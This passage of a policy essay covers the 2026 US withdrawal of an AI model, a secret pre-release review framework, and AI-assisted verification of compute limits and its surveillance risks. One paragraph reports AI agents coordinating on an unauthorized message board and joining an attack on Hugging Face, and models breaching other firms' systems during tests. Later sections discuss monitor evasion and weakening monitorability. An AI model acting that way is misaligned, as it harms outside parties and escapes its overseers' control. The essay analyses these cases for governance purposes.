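Government testers could have checked Anthropic's main claim, probably within days, by giving the same code to Fable and to its competitors' models. It is unclear whether they did. Anthropic said the letter, which was private, gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The government did have some capacity to test, since Anthropic said US officials were among those who had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. But PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complaining that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed.

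It can be reasonable to withdraw a model before knowing how serious its fault is. Suppose that users lose 1 unit a day if the model is withdrawn, that a serious fault would do 20 units of harm a day to other people if it stays available, and that officials put the chance of a serious fault at 10%. The expected harm from waiting is 2 units a day, so they should withdraw the model at once. If a two-day test then shows that the fault is trivial, users will have lost 2 units. Without a test, they would lose 18 if the withdrawal lasted 18 days, as the one in June did. Officials therefore have a stronger case for acting early when they can test quickly.

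Some of this harm is to security itself. Moussouris argued that defenders need AI models to find flaws in this way. Customers may also switch to models that Washington cannot withdraw. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. Most of that growth must have had other causes, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, but the figures show that customers can switch easily.

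### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline and decided not to publish it. One official conceded that the framework documents were unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit suing for the documents, quotes the remark in its *Complaint* (2026). On 4 August the White House described the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies.

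Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, although a developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that even the companies that attended were essentially relying on memory.

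Companies that are not part of the discussions know less about the review, and Semafor reported a worry in the industry that they may not volunteer for something they know so little about. Customers who want early access also lack information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand to become a trusted partner and widespread confusion about how to do so.

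The lawsuit has opened very little of this to the public. In September the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly useless. On 30 October it refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy the month before, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld:

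- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework.
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. Either officials classified it after August, or they now disagree with their colleague who called it unclassified. The government still keeps secret what the framework requires, which companies have joined, and what legal authority it rests on. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

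In the index, the government justified withholding the 28 messages by saying that it had identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the companies supplied. To learn which banks or hospitals needed a model early, officials had to start with information that the model's sellers already had.

### The argument from regulators' ignorance

Three weeks of improvised decisions seem to support people who think governments should not regulate AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, an International Center for Law & Economics essay prompted by the June order, argues that neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge "to determine what AI should become", and that even if they had it, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control. It concludes that arguing over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI is pointless,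 since neither can do it effectively. *CFJ Op-Ed*, a summary from the Committee for Justice, where Jeffrey Depp, who wrote the essay, works, adds that regulators cannot predict how people will use AI or what risks it will pose years from now.

The first step overstates how much regulators need to know. To decide whether to hold back Fable, officials needed to know whether it would help attackers more than existing models did, not what AI should become or what it would be like in five years. Depp's argument applies much better to the choice of trusted partners, where officials ration early access among companies and so need to know who would make good use of it. That is much closer to what Gosplan did. Selling early access to the highest bidder would not solve this, since a rural hospital may need the model more than a bank that can pay more.

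The second step has more evidence behind it. A voluntary scheme turned into a compulsory order within ten days and reached a second company within a month. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this might continue because a government that stands between a company and its revenue can ask for concessions, perhaps reasonable at first and political later. It cites China, where a registration process for AI products became a licensing regime.

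But the power Commerce used on 12 June came from existing export control law, not from Trump's order of 2 June. Commerce also lifted its restrictions within three weeks, so control did not keep growing. Just Security argues that the order could not have created mandatory licensing without support from a statute. If so, the government could still intervene without an AI statute, but officials had to rely on a power meant for something else, with few limits on how they used it. That counts against Depp's conclusion, although a statute could also have given them more power than they took.

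### What developers don't know either

It is fairer to compare regulators with the developers who would otherwise decide alone than with the unreachable ideal Depp uses. Developers also know little about the harm their models may do to other people. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed several weeks to publish a full account of what had happened and why its safeguards had failed. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and some 700 of them had joined the attack. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major laboratory, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety tests.

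OpenAI could not have learned of the danger from a market price, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and was not buying anything. Even a developer that knows of a danger may profit from going ahead. Suppose an early release would earn $100 million but carry a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $200 million, so on average the release would do more harm than good. But if the developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $50 million, so releasing the model is still profitable.

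Compulsory insurance could put a price on such harm, since insurers would charge more for riskier models. But they would first have to estimate the 1%, which they usually do from a long record of losses. The AEI, another free-market think tank, would let practitioners develop standards from experience instead of relying on regulators' guesses. This works well for small, frequent failures, but less well for large ones that harm other people, because the victims bear the losses from which the developer learns.

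All this shows that the developer's judgement deserves no special trust on this question, though not that a government knows more. It also shows that an authority could help by collecting information that the market does not produce. The US framework seems poorly designed to collect it. According to Axios' September report, the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before their release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

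### Ignorance and discretion

In remarks that PYMNTS quotes, Khan complained that the government had not hired experts and that it now had an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. The first complaint is about ignorance and the second about discretion, and they need different remedies.

| Fault | Would better information help? | Would published general rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may have overrated the technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards | Yes | Not by themselves |
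| Anthropic had 90 minutes and no written reasons | No | Yes |
| Smaller laboratories do not know what the framework requires | No | Yes |
| "State of the art" has no clear meaning | Partly | Partly |
| Outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike | Partly | Yes, if courts enforce them |
| The framework has no public incident reports | Yes | Yes, by requiring them |

The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the June order continued this dispute. Sacks denies any connection. Even perfect knowledge of what Fable could do would not settle the question, because an official can know the facts and still apply a stricter standard to a company he dislikes. If a published rule had allowed Commerce to withdraw any model that gave attackers substantially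 more help than the models already on sale, Anthropic could have asked a court to compare Fable with GPT-5.5.

Such a rule would be general and known in advance, as Hayek wanted, but it would be useless without testers who could make the comparison. Officials could also publish a definition of "state of the art" now, but they would need to test new models constantly to keep it current. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* accepts Hayek's point that designers know little and rejects the idea that a diligent agency can get a rule right the first time. A published rule can include dates for revision, which companies can plan for more easily than a surprise letter.

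The government has good reason to keep some things secret. A developer that knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark could train its model to appear less capable, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But Protect Democracy is asking for the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the criteria for access, not for the benchmark or its thresholds.

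Speed is another reason for discretion, since a dangerous model could do great harm while an agency consulted the public. Conner's proposal would preserve most of that speed. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overturn the decision. Anthropic also wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Both proposals would allow an order like the one of 12 June, but officials would have to defend it soon afterwards.

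Secrecy also makes officials' ignorance worse. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators cannot know whether the framework tests for failures like the one at Hugging Face, so they cannot tell the government if it has missed something. The economist Roland Fryer (*The Economics of Regulating AI*) thinks that regulators always lack some information, and that what matters is whether they build systems that reveal it or hide it. Gizmodo reported that in June officials told the Commerce Department's main AI testing unit to stop publishing its reviews of models while they implemented the executive order. By November, staff at a Commerce centre for AI safety were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The White House may now learn more from the government's own testers, but outside researchers have less chance to find those testers' mistakes.

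## Monitoring compliance with the help of AI

The US review of 2026 dealt with models that companies had brought to officials or already released. An authority that limits training runs or caps research also has to search for unreported work, and AI could do much of that searching.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their declared workloads accurately, that these workloads obey the rule, that declared data centres run nothing else, and that nobody has an undeclared data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% in the fourth, they have a 30% chance of catching a well-informed cheat, and spending more on the other three won't raise that chance.

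### Finding the chips

The most basic tool is a register that lists every AI chip, its owner and its location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips, because so few factories can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the production line to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

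A register of owners doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15% of the total, though it searched only for large ones. Analysts can reliably find sites in satellite images if the sites use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They recognize them mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement do. AI could examine far more satellite images than people can, but that won't help if nothing in the image distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

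### Six layers of evidence

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of this evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data the chips ran | Researchers have broken similar features before |
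| Devices that copy network traffic | What the chips sent one another | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips worked, and in what pattern | Small violations fit within the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers | What employees choose to report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Some people lie well |
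| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts reveal | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so a cheat might have to defeat several layers at once. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought that cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, but that governments could set up the other three fairly quickly. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, even if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

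Cloud companies already keep some of the records that monitoring would need. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how they record which hardware each customer reserved and for how long, and track network traffic and power use. They do not collect the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training, and think these companies could probably detect a customer who splits one large job into several small ones if they pooled their records.

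*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum an auditor would do for each customer:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that speed. The total is about 10²⁴ operations, which is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The bill shows the number of chips and days, but the percentage of peak speed used has to be measured. An auditor who accepted a false figure of 20% would calculate half the true total.

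Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but AI may make it less effective by reducing the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose 20 people know about a violation and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14%. *Article X* of the draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would cancel contracts that forbid such reports and offer anonymous ways to make them. This could make each person more likely to report a violation, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who know about it.

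Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems could take over this role too, if a treaty required developers to train those that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, similarly proposes agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty, partly because states may find monitoring hard to accept. Somebody would still have to check that a developer had trained its agents this way and had not later reversed the training.

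### Reading every record

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could monitor compliance without waiting for new devices. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to the companies' messages, code and logs. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means that much of the evidence exists. Inspectors could direct AI agents to search it and refer possible violations to people.

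If a hypothetical developer runs 100,000 workloads in a year and an engineer needs two hours to read the code and logs of each, inspectors would need about 100 full-time engineers. At $500,000 a year each, the low end of pay for senior engineers in frontier AI, they would cost $50 million a year for that one company. AI could do most of this reading for much less. An AI inspector can also read the entry for each job separately, which removes one reason to rely on crude totals as Gosplan did.

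### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 workloads are forbidden, and that an AI checker catches 99% of forbidden workloads but wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. It will find about 10 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. To raise that share substantially, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer permitted workloads, since catching every violation would barely change it.

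| Permitted workloads wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Inspectors could pass every flagged workload to a second checker. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only about 10 false alarms would remain. But a second copy of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and even a different model might misjudge the same unusual experiment.

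A false alarm may expose a project's secrets or delay it, so an alarm should only prompt an inquiry, as with Cybersyn's alerts. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification and move on to focused investigations, temporary pauses and partial penalties only if they still have doubts.

The best recent measurement comes from a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and trained a simple model on readings from permitted work only. The model flagged any readings that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

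This is a very good result, but the chip was running only a small model, and 10,000 chips with the same error rate would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. This seems feasible for frontier training because it uses thousands of chips for weeks.

Kimpson's monitor learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything unlike them. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This is a bigger problem in a laboratory than in an ordinary data centre, because researchers' work involves trying new things. They would have to record each new kind of work with the inspectors before starting it, or put up with frequent alarms.

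Checkers that read text need the same care. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for models cheating in its own tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, compared its results with cases they had found by hand, and still treated its count as a minimum.

### Inspecting secrets in a sealed system

The proposal in AI Frontiers would expose American companies' trade secrets to Chinese inspectors, and vice versa. The article argues that both governments can steal most of these secrets anyway. That may be true of some secrets, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to hand over the rest. A similar fear of spying led Khrushchev to limit inspections. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

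Cryptographers have a partial answer, which Lawfare explains in plain terms. One party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other party only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The program could be an AI inspector. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, worked out a version for inventors, who face a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described: an investor cannot judge an idea without seeing it, and once he has seen it he need not pay. Their solution works as follows:

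1. The inventor and the investor each give instructions to an AI agent.
2. Both agents run inside a sealed computing environment, which neither party can look into.
3. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If they agree, the system releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If they do not, it deletes everything.

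An inspection could use the same arrangement. An AI model would read the developer's code and logs and output only a verdict, such as "compliant". Operators can then wipe the model's memory of a rival's training methods, which they can't do with a human inspector. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes that no confidential data leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The developer would commit to its records in advance, and the verifier would check a random sample of them.

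Mistakes by an AI model that inspects training runs are harder to contain than mistakes by AI agents that negotiate a price. Stephenson and colleagues allow for negotiating agents that make mistakes, and limit the damage by capping what the investor's agent can spend and letting the inventor's agent refuse a low offer. A spending cap would not limit the harm if an inspecting model wrongly cleared a dangerous training run.

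The seal may also fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If the chance of detecting each provider's breach is *p*, and each conspirator would pay a penalty *C*, the secret is safe as long as it is worth no more than:

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, one provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to 25. If three providers would have to work together to steal the secret, it can be worth up to about 286. But the method of training a frontier model may be worth billions, and a provider acting on its government's orders might face no penalty at all. Baker and colleagues add that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware.

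*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a mutually trusted AI could check complicated facts about a model without revealing anything else, but only if the technology develops favourably. For now, sealed inspection seems better suited to answering narrow questions, such as whether a run stayed under a limit, than to determining what an experiment was for.

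### Whose model does the inspecting

Developers must trust that the inspecting model will not leak their secrets, and inspectors must trust that developers have not tampered with it. The companies under inspection also build the most capable models, so an American regulator that used OpenAI's model to inspect Anthropic would be relying on a competitor. China would be unlikely to accept inspections of its laboratories by either company's model.

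Each side could supply a model, but then they would need a rule for when the two disagree. If inspectors act whenever either model raises an alarm, the false alarms could nearly double, to about 2,000 in the earlier example, and each government could harass the other's laboratories. If inspectors act only when both models raise an alarm, each government can protect its own laboratories by building a model that doesn't flag their violations.

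History suggests that two rival countries would rather send their own inspectors than rely on a neutral body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance under 31 agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, and otherwise used a body that the treaty had created (26%) or an existing outside organization (21%). Each country trusts its own inspectors because it chose and trained them. A government might not be sure of an AI inspector, even one it built, because nobody can yet read a model's loyalties from its weights.

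AI agents now do much of the research under inspection, which raises the same difficulty. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), people typically use one frontier agent to watch another. The institute tests new models before release for properties that make such monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable (Pachocki, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Even an honest company that gives inspectors all its logs might therefore not know what its own agents were doing.

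### Whether developers' AI improves as fast

Better AI helps whoever has it, and developers have the newest models first. A law could require them to give inspectors the same model on the same day, but the inspectors would then depend on a tool made by the company they were inspecting.

Inspectors do have one lasting advantage, because a cheat has to stay hidden for the whole training run. If each day of a secret run carries an independent 1% chance of discovery, the cheat has a 63% chance of being caught over 100 days, but only 18% over 20 days. By shortening runs, more efficient training methods help cheats even if neither side's AI gets better at hiding runs or finding them.

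The experiments so far provide little evidence of how well monitoring would work against a determined opponent with good AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that classifiers sorted workloads well when operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's study in November did test this, and the monitor did well. But Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the monitor and adapts to it, which an AI agent could do continuously.

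How well inspectors keep up with developers probably depends on the kind of evidence. Chips take up space and use electricity whatever software they run, so AI is unlikely to let a developer hide a very large training run. But a developer's AI could write plausible accounts of what an experiment was for as quickly as an inspector's AI could read them. AI should therefore help more with enforcing a limit on large training runs than with enforcing a rule that exempts safety research.

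### Detection and penalties

Catching a cheat deters others only if the cheat is penalized. Suppose that cheating gains 100, that the penalty is 500, and that cheats keep their gain even when caught. The expected penalty is 500 times the chance of detection, so cheating has no expected gain once that chance reaches 20%. If AI raises the chance from 10% to 30%, the expected result of cheating goes from a gain of 50 to a loss of 50.

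Deterrence requires a penalty, which AI cannot supply. A government can fine a company or close its data centre, but nobody can reliably punish a sovereign state, as the IAEA found with North Korea. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and even attacks among the possible responses, but note that these also hurt the countries that use them. If a state sees only a one in five chance that others will impose the penalty of 500, its expected penalty when caught is 100, so only certain detection would deter it.

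Monitoring can still support an agreement that both sides prefer to a race. Harack and colleagues think verification can help countries escape the prisoner's dilemma. If the United States could see that China had resumed training, it could resume too, and China would lose the advantage it had hoped to gain. The United States could carry out this threat without a court, but the threat works only if the cheating is discovered before the cheating country's lead is too large to close.

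### What better monitoring leaves open

AI can make inspections cheaper, extend them to every workload and protect more secrets, but better inspections don't determine what the rule should be. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors could prove a model had used fewer than a given number of operations without knowing whether that made anyone safer. They treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

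Using AI also doesn't make unclear categories clearer. An AI could apply Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities research more consistently than a team of auditors, and might reduce the 6% error they estimate. But when informed people disagree about whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, the model's answer has no more authority than theirs. If inspectors always accepted it, the model's developers would in effect decide what the rule meant.

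Even perfect records of every chip would not show what was lost because of a rule, since they cannot include research that nobody has thought of yet.

### Surveillance

A system that can read every message in a laboratory can read messages elsewhere too. Governments have long been able to collect more than their officials could read, which protected people to some extent. AI removes most of that protection. Acemoglu's point about Stalin applies here, since better information makes a bad government more effective.

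How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on whether inspectors watch chips or people. A power meter in a large data centre reveals little about anyone's life, but network records are more sensitive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, and notes that compute has far more mixed uses than material for bombs. Those records could concern hospitals, newspapers and ministries as well as AI developers. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It goes furthest, because it would allow inspectors to monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on restricted research, even if they have since left the field.

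To limit the danger, Baker and colleagues would confine monitoring to activities that use thousands of chips for months, rely on technology that keeps data confidential, and require several parties to approve before the system is used to shut down chips. They decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable, because governments could abuse them.

The first of these safeguards will weaken if dangerous models need less compute, because to keep up, an authority would have to inspect ever smaller machines and track the people who know how to train models. It would be safer to write the minimum size for inspection into law, so that officials could not lower it without a new vote, and to accept that the rule will eventually stop working.

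Sealed inspection helps only as long as nobody changes what the inspection program reports. A program that reports whether a training run exceeded a limit could be updated to report which employees had criticized the government. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have a reason to examine every update and reject that one. Within a single country, the update may need only the government's approval, unless a court or an independent body also has to sign it.
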